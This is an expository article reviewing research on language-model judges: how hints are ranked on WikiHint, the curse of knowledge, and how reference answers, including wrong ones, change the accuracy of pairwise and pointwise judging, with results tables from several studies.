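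The ties at the top occur because Convergence measures what a hint rules out for a reader who knows as much as the model. "He is called the King of Pop" scores 1, and so does a hint naming Michael Jackson's two wives, although far fewer people could use the second. Both of the original tungsten hints would also score 1, because only one element is named after heavy stone and only one is standard in old light bulbs. The toolkit's separate Familiarity measure uses the popularity of the Wikipedia pages for the people and things in a hint. It gives the King of Pop hint 0.98 and the wives hint 0.30.

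In the HintEval study, Convergence had a respectable correlation of 0.61 with human ratings, but the raters scored how well each hint narrowed down the possible answers. A hint can do that without being the most helpful one.

Researchers have since used Convergence to choose text for models to read, for example in *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026). Sorting hints by Convergence has had mixed results. In *Exploring Hint Generation Approaches in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues (2024) gave the model T5-3B hints in various orders and quantities. T5-3B did best with the hints in their original order in seven of twelve settings, and with the hints sorted by Convergence in the other five.

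### What does the human ranking measure?

The WikiHint workers, hired through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, could see the answer when they ranked their own hints. Three reviewers checked each submission, but the dataset contains only the writer's ranking.

Each question has only one human ranking, so the data can't show how often two people would agree. An accuracy of 64% could therefore be mediocre or close to the best any judge could do. The best possible accuracy is fairly likely to be low, because workers had to give every hint a different rank, even if they thought two were equally good, and four of the ten pairs for each question are between neighbouring ranks. HintRank was more accurate when the ranks were further apart, as one would expect if the order of many neighbouring hints was arbitrary.

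Comparing the prompts is also difficult because an answer-aware judge has the same information as the ranker, which alone might bring their verdicts closer together. Suppose that knowing the answer leads both the ranker and the model to overrate the clue "heavy stone". Supplying the answer would then raise the model's accuracy while making its choices worse for readers. Even a gain of ten points on WikiHint would therefore not show that the answer helps a model find the more helpful hint.

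Better-ranked hints were also slightly shorter, averaging 17.0 words at rank 1 and 18.3 at rank 5. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that concise hints are easier to follow. A short hint may also seem sufficient to someone who already knows the answer. The 1.3-word difference is too small to strongly support either explanation, but it would slightly lower a judge's agreement with the human ranking if the judge favours longer text.

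### Does knowing the answer make a hint look easier?

People who know something find it hard to judge what others can work out, a tendency psychologists call the curse of knowledge. The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythm of a song for a listener to identify. The tappers expected listeners to succeed half the time, but the listeners recognised only 2.5% of 120 melodies. They heard only the taps, without the tune that the tappers had in their heads.

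This error was in the overall level of difficulty, so it would not necessarily spoil a ranking. If knowing the answer made every hint look 20 points easier, the order would stay the same. To rank hints, a judge only has to tell easier ones from harder ones, which psychologists call resolution. It doesn't have to get the overall level right, which they call calibration.

*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) reports four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers. Learning the answers made people's estimates less accurate. Tullis and Feder attribute this to a loss of useful cues. Struggling with a question is some evidence that it is hard, but once people have learned the answer, their own experience is a poorer guide. Reducing people's reliance on their own knowledge did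 not make their estimates more accurate. If the same is true of models, telling an answer-aware judge to imagine a reader who doesn't know the answer may not help much.

People who know the answer can still make useful judgments. *Predicting others' memory performance* reports three experiments in which people judged how well cue words would help others remember target words. Some had written the cues themselves, much as WikiHint's workers wrote their hints. The judgments were better than chance but less accurate than people's judgments about their own memory. WikiHint's rankings are probably also informative but noisy.

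Comparing the two WikiHint prompts cannot show whether the curse of knowledge affects models, because a model may be able to answer the question with either prompt. Testing this would require questions that the model cannot answer by itself.

*Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (Jangra and Muresan, 2025) provides some relevant evidence from a study of tutoring. In it, 41 adults attempted 30 science questions and could ask for hints on 20 of them. After each question, they saw the answer and said whether each hint had given it away. The researchers also used a language model to detect such hints, but when it flagged one, learners agreed only 27% of the time. For example, one question asked for the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust. The model flagged a hint that mentioned bauxite as giving away aluminium, but the learner who saw it disagreed. Another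 hint for the same question, which mentioned foil and cans, worked very well.

The bauxite case looks like the curse of knowledge in a model, but the model also missed 82% of the hints that learners said had given the answer away. So it was poor at predicting what learners would find obvious, and didn't just overestimate them. The learners gave their opinions after seeing the answer, so hindsight may have affected them too.

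### Can anyone tell which text will help?

If knowing the answer distorts judgment, people who don't know it could judge instead. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested such people with plans, which are step-by-step instructions for solving a problem. In the study, 126 people worked on 300 maths and trivia questions, each with two plans written by language models. Before starting a question, participants said which plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random.

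The researchers estimated how much each plan helped from the accuracy and speed of the people who used it. Skilled people might succeed even with a bad plan, so the calculation adjusts for ability. For accuracy it assumes that

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when attempted with that plan, and γ is how strongly skill affects the result. A similar formula for the time taken uses the same skill and difficulty. One plan is more helpful than another for the same question if its difficulty is lower.

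The plan that most participants preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of maths questions and 56% of trivia questions, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o, as a pairwise judge, picked the more helpful plan for 59% and 56%. With about 150 questions of each type, these figures have standard errors of around 4 points, so GPT-4o's advantage over the participants on maths is uncertain. Not knowing the answers clearly did not make people good at predicting what would help them.

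Some plans failed in ways that were hard to foresee. For a trivia question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, people preferred a plan that told them to look up his "biggest box office hit" to one that mentioned his "major films". Five people who followed the preferred plan searched for "biggest box office hit" and landed on the page for the film "John Carter", which didn't help them. Hints are shorter than plans and have fewer ways to go wrong, so their effects may be easier to predict.

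GPT-4o agreed with the participants' preferences on 67% of maths questions and 69% of trivia questions, about 10 percentage points more often than it identified the plan that actually helped. WikiHint's accuracies measure agreement with a person's opinion, so they too might overstate how well the judges identify helpful hints.

Researchers have tested hints on people who didn't know the answer. In the HintEval study, 30 participants answered 89 of 500 questions unaided and 401 after seeing hints. But participants in this study, like those in the WikiHint and TriviaHG studies, could read the hints one after another until they got the answer. Someone who succeeds after the third hint has also read the first two, so these studies show that a set of hints helps, but not which hint is best.

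Researchers could build a better standard for ranking by giving each reader who fails a question one random hint and recording how often each hint leads to the right answer. They could then compare how well answer-aware and answer-agnostic judges predict those success rates. This would cost much more than asking the person who wrote the hints to rank them. With 20 readers per hint, WikiHint's test set would require 10,000 attempts, and each success rate would still have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

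## What does a reference answer change when a question has one correct answer?

A reference answer has a much larger effect when the candidates are themselves answers and only one of them is right than it did on WikiHint, where telling untrained judges the answer raised their accuracy by less than half a point. Suppose one chatbot says that the element with the symbol W is tungsten and another says it is tantalum. A judge with a reference only has to check which candidate matches it, instead of working out the answer first.

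The gain should come mainly from questions the judge would get wrong. If a judge can answer a share q of the questions, always chooses correctly on those and guesses on the rest, its pairwise accuracy without a reference is

q + (1 − q)/2

A judge that can answer 70% of the questions would score 85%. With correct references, it could in principle score 100% whatever q is, as long as it can tell when two answers mean the same thing. Real judges score lower than this formula predicts, even on questions they can answer, because a wrong candidate answer sometimes misleads them.

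### GPT-4 as its own reference

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions. They showed it each pair in both orders, for 20 comparisons in total, and counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. It failed 14 times with the default prompt. A step-by-step prompt, which told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading, cut the failures to 6. Adding a reference answer cut them to 3.

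GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, in a separate call and without seeing the candidates, so the reference added no outside knowledge. Under the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 solved the problem with the candidates in view and often repeated their mistakes exactly, so the reference seems to have helped because GPT-4 wrote it without seeing them. The test is tiny, and the difference between 6 and 3 failures could easily be luck, but the drop from 14 to 3 probably isn't.

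The weakness of this method is that the judge may get the question wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references for its 40 maths and reasoning questions. Fifteen had either a wrong final answer or a right one reached by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, so a judge that relied on this reference would reject every correct answer.

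### When the judge cannot answer the question

Krumdick and colleagues (revised April 2026) also measured how much a judge's own ability matters. They corrected the MT-Bench references and added BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions. Analysts at a financial services company wrote each question and its reference answer from scratch, which took about an hour per pair, including checking. One question gives the terms of a two-year telephone lease and asks how it affects the company's accounts at the end of the first calendar year.

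Six language models produced 1,200 responses to questions from the two sets. Three people graded each response, marking it wrong if any part was wrong. After dropping the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict, the researchers made 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Five of the six models then served as pairwise judges. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, couldn't reliably produce a verdict in the right format. The judges could reason before answering and saw each pair in both orders. If a judge changed its choice after the swap, the result counted as a tie.

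Each judge worked under three conditions: with no reference, with an answer it had written itself, and with the human reference. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human graders, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly as a candidate.

| Judge | Answered correctly? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
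| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | No | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with the graders much less on questions it had failed than on those it had answered correctly. Phi 4 did no better than chance on the questions it had failed. The human reference closed most of this gap for all five judges, as one would expect if it helps mainly by supplying a missing answer. But it also helped on questions the judges had answered correctly, so a judge that can solve a problem may still misjudge someone else's solution.

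Giving the judges their own answers as references helped all five on questions they had answered correctly and none on questions they had answered incorrectly. Most of the drops on the latter are within the margin of error, but the pattern explains why the 2023 method worked and where it stops working. An independent solution protects the judge from being misled by the candidates, but if that solution is wrong, the judge will favor a candidate that makes the same mistake.

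Whether a judge should use a reference it wrote itself therefore depends on how often it answers correctly. GPT-4o gained 0.08 on questions it had answered correctly and lost 0.14 on the others. By a rough calculation, the gains and losses cancel out if it answers about 64% of the questions correctly. It had correctly answered 68% of BFF-Bench and 75% of the corrected MT-Bench questions, so it should gain slightly overall. Its overall F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses, did rise from 0.82 to 0.86. With the human references, it reached 0.95.

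The people who graded the responses saw the human reference and were told to grade as if it were correct. Some of the improvement from giving a judge the same reference may therefore come from sharing the graders' standard rather than from knowing the correct answer better. For example, one BFF-Bench question asks for the loan-to-value ratio of a class of securities. The reference gets 34.5% by subtracting the sponsor's retained part of the loan from the collateral value before dividing. A response that divided by the full value would get 33.3%, and the graders would have had to mark it wrong. Cases like this probably account for little of the gain, because the analysts had screened out ambiguous questions, but they would be a bigger problem in a less carefully built dataset.

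The pairs also suit references unusually well, since exactly one response in each is correct.

### A small judge with the answer and a large one without

On WikiHint, moving from an 8B to a 70B model improved accuracy far more than supplying the answer did. On questions with one correct answer, supplying a reference can help more than using a larger model. In pointwise judging, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference had an F1 of 0.85, while GPT-4o without one had 0.77. For pairs, the scores were 0.85 and 0.82, a difference within the margin of error. *Reference-Guided Verdict* had already noted in 2024 that models that got a question wrong could still grade answers to it accurately once they had the reference.

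Those judges are old, and current models can answer many more questions. But Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, found that references still matter a great deal when no model could know the answer from memory. Their 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells, and many ask for a figure such as the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that meet a condition. The researchers computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

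Judges marked each answer right or wrong, so this is pointwise judging. When given the computed answer, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the true label 99.4% of the time (kappa 0.98). Without it, agreement fell to 84.9% (kappa 0.56). A judge that rejected every answer would have agreed 79.6% of the time, so 84.9% is only a modest improvement over that baseline. The prompt with the computed answer also included an error tolerance, such as 5% for a median, so not all of the gain comes from the answer itself.

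Giving Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the computed answer raised its kappa from 0.11 to 0.62. This was slightly higher than Claude's 0.56 without the answer, though their raw agreement was almost identical.

These errors also changed the ranking of the six systems. Claude ranked all six correctly when it had the computed answers. Without those answers, both small Qwen judges gave first place to a system that answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time, presumably because its wrong answers read well.

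Giving the judge source material instead of the answer works only if the material contains the answer. Han and colleagues gave Claude up to eight retrieved passages, along with the database queries for the one system that used them, and kappa rose only from 0.56 to 0.58. A judge can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers from a few passages. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a much larger benefit on HaluEval, a dataset of correct and fabricated answers, where the source text directly supports the right answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right and on wrong answers, was 0.65 with neither aid, 0.85 with the source text and 0.92 with the reference. The reference helped more than the source text partly because the correct answers in that test repeat the reference, which makes them easier to judge than correct answers worded differently.

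### Can reasoning replace a reference?

A judge that reasons at length before its verdict can work out its own answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports results for 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text, so they can't work through a problem first. As pairwise judges on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6%.

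GPT-5.6 then wrote one short reference per question, and the decision models separately checked each response against it. Eleven of the 14 now scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 judging the pairs with reasoning (93.1%) and not clearly worse than Claude Opus 5.5 (94.7%). The weakest model, Kev-4B, gained the most, from 66.6% to 88.0%.

An ordinary language model of similar size, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 65.6% to 84.0% when it could reason first. That gain is close to Kev-4B's gain from the reference, which supports the idea that reasoning and references have much the same effect on questions like these. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

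A researcher also only needs to produce a reference once per question. In a test with 16 responses to each question, one GPT-5.6 reference and 16 calls to a decision model called Jev cost about half a cent, compared with eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But every verdict on the question then depends on the same reference, so if GPT-5.6 gets it wrong, all 16 checks will use the wrong standard.

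### Are judges too generous without a reference?

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested pointwise judges in three languages. They first tested the judges' knowledge of the task, then had them mark answers correct or incorrect with and without a reference. Without a reference, the judges tended to mark wrong answers correct. Adding one changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human annotations suggested that these changes generally improved the verdicts.

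The 85% is the most extreme result, but the direction of the error fits other evidence. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that when judges rate single responses without a reference, their scores bunch near the top of the scale because most responses look strong on their own. In the solar cell study, the two small Qwen judges accepted 46% and 58% of wrong answers when they were given only the question and the answer being judged.

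Claude Opus 5.5 erred mostly in the other direction, rejecting 31% of the correct answers and accepting 11% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers were about four times as common as correct ones, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Claude estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 23.0%, close enough to the true 20.4% that anyone who checked only that average would have thought the judge was working well.

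Generous scoring matters less in pairwise judging, because the judge can't favour both candidates. The judge errs only when it overrates the incorrect answer by more than the correct one, perhaps because the incorrect answer is more fluent. So these findings shouldn't be applied directly to pairwise judging. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend trying a judge on a sample with references before relying on it without them, and that advice still applies.

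### What happens when the reference is wrong?

Krumdick and colleagues tested this by editing the human references so that they kept their style but gave a wrong answer. They also tried random references from other questions, and GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges, shown below, was in line with the paper's pointwise results.

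| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified by people | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

The verified GPT-4o answers did nearly as well as the human ones, and the difference is within the margin of error. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it, and that checking a model's answers is good enough when writing references by hand is too expensive. They add that using a judge's own answers as references may make it favor its own responses more.

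A wrong reference was much worse than no reference, and worse than an irrelevant one. Judges mostly seem to have ignored references about other questions, but when a reference looked right and contained an error, they tended to reject correct responses.

A false reference answer also misleads models that mark physics. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked students' answers without a reference solution, with a correct one and with a deliberately false one. On curriculum questions, their average error was about 4% to 12% of the available marks without a solution or with a correct one, and 29% to 60% with the false one. With the false solution, some correct answers got almost no marks. The ranking of the students' answers was less affected. Gemini's rank correlation with human marks was 0.85 without a solution and 0.74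 with the false one.

That gives some reason to hope that a wrong reference would do less damage in pairwise judging, where only the order matters. But I have only modest hope, because judges' own wrong answers did not help them on any set of pairs, and GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16.

### When judges ignore the reference

Judges can also make the opposite mistake. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and tested whether 13 pointwise judges still graded by them. The questions came from four existing datasets. For "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?", they might replace Shere Khan with the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o then wrote one sentence naming each. A judge that follows the substituted reference should accept Bing Russell and reject Shere Khan.

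Some substitutes were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible mistakes that GPT-5 suggested, such as "glaciers" for "volcanoes" in a question about what Iceland is made of. The researchers kept only substitutes that conflicted with what the judges would have answered.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the judges lost when the reference changed. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine, and SciQ contains school science questions. The last four rows show attempts to prevent this loss in GPT-4o by changing the prompt.

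| Judge and prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
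| GPT-4o, given worked examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o, step by step, majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Most of GPT-4o's errors came from rejecting a candidate that matched the reference. When the reference was replaced with a random substitute, it accepted matching candidates only 27% of the time on NQ-Open and 14% on SciQ. The task itself wasn't too hard for the judges, since the drop almost disappeared when the substitute happened to be what a judge would have answered anyway. The drop was larger when the substitute was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model has less reason to be confident.

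None of the prompts solved the problem. A plain instruction to rely on the reference helped in every column but left a large gap. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible substitutes but hurt with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. In the Mowgli case, its reasoning cited the correct answer, Shere Khan.

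Lee and colleagues' results don't really support their claim that this is a fundamental limitation of model judges. It looks more like a weakness of older models, and one that training a model to reason mostly removes. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost far less accuracy than the ordinary version, and GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. Larger models without built-in reasoning were no better than smaller ones, and asking GPT-4o to reason did not remove most of the weakness.

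The reasoning models' remaining mistakes were also more sensible. On SciQ with random substitutes, the 4B reasoning version of Qwen3 accepted 93% of the candidates that matched the reference, but it also accepted 76% of the correct candidates that contradicted the reference. Accepting those candidates violates the instructions, though a user who cares about the truth might prefer it.

These results differ from those in physics, where the judges deferred to false solutions, probably because the references differed in how believable they were. Judges without built-in reasoning tended to overrule absurd references, such as one saying that Mowgli's enemy is Bing Russell, but were much more likely to follow references that were merely mistaken. In practice, errors in references are more like the dropped minus sign in the triangle problem, so judges are likely to follow them.

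### Should the judge follow the reference or overrule it?

Whether a judge should follow a reference that conflicts with its own answer depends partly on what the verdict is for. If a test deliberately uses fictional facts, or an examiner wants answers that follow a particular convention, the reference is correct by definition and the judge should follow it. Lee and colleagues have this kind of case in mind. They also point out that facts change, so the conflicting reference may be more recent than the judge's training data.

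If the aim is to find the true answer, the judge should follow whichever source is more likely to be right. Let r be the probability that the reference is correct and j the probability that the judge's own answer is, and suppose that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that the reference is right and the judge wrong, as opposed to the reverse, are

r(1 − j) : j(1 − r)

These odds favour the reference whenever r is greater than j. If 98% of a set of verified references are correct, and the judge can answer 68% of the questions, as GPT-4o could on BFF-Bench, the odds are about 23 to 1 in favour of the reference. For MT-Bench's original references, r would be 62.5% if all 15 faulty ones had wrong final answers, and the odds would be 1.8 to 1 in favour of a judge that could answer 75% of the questions.

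A judge's reliability also varies from question to question, so a blanket rule is cruder than it needs to be. GPT-4o sometimes had good reason to overrule Krumdick and colleagues' wrong references. When one reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, GPT-4o caught the error and marked the correct response as correct, although it had been told that the reference was always right. But in most cases where judges accepted a response that contradicted a wrong reference, they had made a reasoning error, such as claiming that the two agreed. A judge that is allowed to overrule the reference will also do so when the judge itself is wrong.

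Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, suggest treating answers that match a reference differently from answers that don't. People fact-checked answers that an existing dataset had graded against references. Only about 4% of the answers graded correct were factually wrong, but about 30% of those graded incorrect were factually right. The references were often incomplete or out of date, so a correct answer could easily fail to match.

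The pointwise grader FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference. If there is no match, it checks the answer against a short factual note that a model has compiled from Wikipedia without seeing that answer. On correct answers, FactForm's average error was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for a judge that saw only the references and answered yes or no. On wrong answers, FactForm's error was 0.07, compared with 0.03 for that judge, so the method increases false acceptances but reduces false rejections by more.

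A match between the candidate answer and the reference is more trustworthy when the two come from independent sources, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If the same model wrote both, it may have just repeated its own mistake, which is one more reason to have people check model-written references.

Under the same approach, a judge comparing a pair would choose the candidate that matches the reference if only one does, and look for other evidence if neither does. The judge could also report a suspected error in the reference separately from its verdict, as Krumdick and colleagues had their human graders do. The graders graded every response as if the reference were correct and put any objections in a notes box, where someone could check them before changing the reference for every other response.

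## Does a reference answer help when many answers are good?

A candidate answer that contradicts a sound reference is wrong if the question has only one correct answer, but it may just be different if many answers are good. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for "happy" and "joyful" to be put in the correct word group. One candidate, "Happy -> Emotions", omits the second word. The other, "Emotions", covers both. GPT-4's own answer, used as the reference, was that the words are synonyms. With that reference in the prompt, GPT-4 faulted both candidates for not mentioning synonyms and chose the incomplete one.

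Reference answers can be incomplete even for short factual questions. During development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), the researchers found that some of their lists of expected answers lacked valid synonyms, because many models kept giving the same unlisted word. For a summary or a blog post, no list could cover all the good answers.

### When is the better candidate the closer one?

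A reference can still help on an open-ended question if the better candidate usually resembles it more. Suppose a judge gives equal weight to its own impression of the candidates and to their resemblance to the reference. If both signals have normally distributed noise and their errors are independent, the judge's accuracy is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(a) + Φ⁻¹(s)) / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a is the judge's accuracy without the reference, and s is the share of pairs in which the better candidate is closer to the reference.

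If the better candidate is closer to the reference in 70% of pairs, a judge that is right 75% of the time by itself improves to 80% when given the reference. If resemblance to the reference is unrelated to quality (s = 50%), its accuracy falls to 68%. A judge that starts at 90% gains nothing when s is 70% and falls to 82% when s is 50%. So references should help weak judges more than strong ones, and should do harm when good answers vary a lot. A judge that perfectly weighted its own assessment against resemblance to the reference would never lose accuracy, so a loss suggests that the judge is relying on the reference too much.

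*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides data for a rough check. It has 438 instructions of 11 kinds, each with a human-written answer, and 1,752 pairs of model responses. Four people rated each pair without seeing the human-written answer, so any benefit a model judge gets from that answer can't come from sharing a reference with the raters, as it might have with the finance questions in BFF-Bench.

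Lyu and colleagues measured how often a judge agreed with the majority of three of the four people, averaged over all four groups of three. Adding the human-written answer raised agreement from 59.4% to 62.6% for GPT-4, from 64.8% to 66.4% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 66.2% to 67.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. Individual people scored 67.0% by the same measure. With the human-written answer, the smallest judge, another Llama 3.1 model, fell from 58.7% to 56.8% and did worse in nine of the 11 categories. They suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to use a reference properly.

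The table below shows the change for the other three judges, in percentage points. The "closer" column shows how often people preferred the response closer in meaning to the human-written one. A small language model, RoBERTa, measured the closeness.

| Type of instruction | Closer | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 71.5% | +3.5 | +2.8 | −5.0 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 70.0% | +3.3 | +0.7 | +7.0 |
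| Extraction | 69.9% | +1.5 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 68.8% | +8.3 | +4.2 | +8.2 |
| Rewriting | 64.8% | +1.5 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Generation, such as a poem | 64.1% | −1.0 | −0.8 | +6.2 |
| Classification | 61.9% | +5.4 | +5.6 | +2.1 |
| Summarisation | 61.0% | +5.7 | +2.5 | −1.1 |
| Open questions | 60.5% | +4.2 | +1.7 | −3.2 |
| Combining several documents | 55.5% | +4.8 | −2.0 | +2.5 |
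| Brainstorming | 48.4% | +0.1 | 0.0 | −2.8 |

The categories at the ends of the table mostly fit the prediction. The reference helped none of the judges in brainstorming, where closeness to it did not predict what people preferred, but it helped all three with questions about a supplied text. Fact checking is an exception for Llama, and the categories in the middle of the table show no clear pattern. There are only about 160 pairs per category, so many of these differences are probably noise.

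Lyu and colleagues also tried references written by GPT-4 Turbo, but all four judges agreed with people more when the reference was human-written. Yet when the judges compared model responses directly with the human-written ones, they strongly preferred the model responses. A reference can evidently help even if the judge would rate it below the candidates, perhaps because it contains something the judge would otherwise miss.

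They chose a method for each category, using the reference only where it had helped. Llama 3.1 70B then reached 69.4%. They chose the methods using the same pairs that produced this score, so it is probably a little too high.

### Can the reference be fitted to the candidates?

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the irrelevant differences between reference and candidates. In their method, RevisEval, a model picks one of the two candidates at random and rewrites it to be as good as possible, using the other as a guide. The judge then uses the rewritten text as the reference. In the "happy" and "joyful" case, this produced the reference "Emotions", and GPT-4 chose the complete answer.

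The table shows GPT-4's accuracy as a pairwise judge on three sets of human preferences. AlpacaFarm contains general requests to a chatbot, while LLMBar contains pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't.

| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4's own answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% |
| Rewritten candidate | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% |

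An ordinary reference helped a lot on LLMBar, made almost no difference on MT-Bench and hurt on AlpacaFarm. Zhang and colleagues explain that LLMBar instructions tend to have a single ideal response, which an ordinary reference can supply. The rewritten candidate did better on the two more open-ended sets, but beat using no reference by only 2 points. The method needs an extra model call, but that alone doesn't account for the gain. A majority vote over three judgments without a reference scored 81.2%, 71.9% and 74.9%.

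Reference answers did the clearest harm in pointwise judging of story endings. Using a human-written ending as the reference lowered the Kendall correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's from 0.24 to 0.18, while using a rewritten one raised it to 0.25. For one story about a toddler eating an apple, the human-written ending had the child choke at a party. A judge that treats this ending as the standard could give a lower score to any ending in which the child doesn't choke.

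Across six tasks, ordinary references were most useful where they resembled the candidate answers. GPT-4 did 1.20 times as well with a reference as without one on translation, where the resemblance was highest, but 0.74 times as well on story endings, where it was lowest.

If the model leaves an error in the candidate it rewrites, the reference will contain that error as if it were correct. The reference will also usually be closer to that candidate than to the other one. Choosing which candidate to rewrite at random keeps the method fair on average, but an individual verdict may still depend on which one was chosen.

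### Is it the reference or the instructions?

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues) reports the largest test of references on open-ended tasks. In it, 11 open-weight models judged 1,385 pairs from five human-labelled datasets: MT-Bench, InstruSum (summaries written to specific instructions), part of HREF, and the natural and adversarial parts of LLMBar. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote the references. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

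They were mainly interested in how the prompt tells the judge to use the reference. LLMBar's earlier prompt only supplies a reference, while HREF's tells the judge to compare the candidates with it on three of five criteria (following the instruction, natural language and factual accuracy). RefEval, their best prompt, describes the reference as a successful response. It tells the judge to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each candidate matches it, and it discourages content that goes beyond it. RefMatch tells the judge to decide only which candidate is more similar to the reference, but not to count shared words or formatting if a candidate fails the instruction.

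The table shows average accuracy over the 11 judges. "Adversarial" refers to the LLMBar pairs in which the worse response has an appealing style but doesn't do what the user asked.

| Prompt | Reference? | All five datasets | Adversarial | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Base | No | 72.3% | 61.7% | 74.6% |
| LLMBar-Ref | Yes | 74.0% | 66.3% | 74.5% |
| HREF-Base | No | 72.5% | 54.0% | 76.5% |
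| HREF-Ref | Yes | 74.8% | 62.3% | 76.5% |
| Ref-Free, the authors' own | No | 73.7% | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| RefEval-Rules | Yes | 75.2% | 67.2% | 76.0% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% | 74.9% | 76.7% |

The headline result, RefEval's 6.8-point lead over LLMBar-Base, combines the effects of several changes. Adding a reference to an LLMBar-family prompt gained 1.7 points. Rewording LLMBar-Base into Ref-Free, which also has no reference, gained 1.4. If these effects add up, they account for 3.1 points, and the other 3.7 presumably come from the instructions on using the reference.

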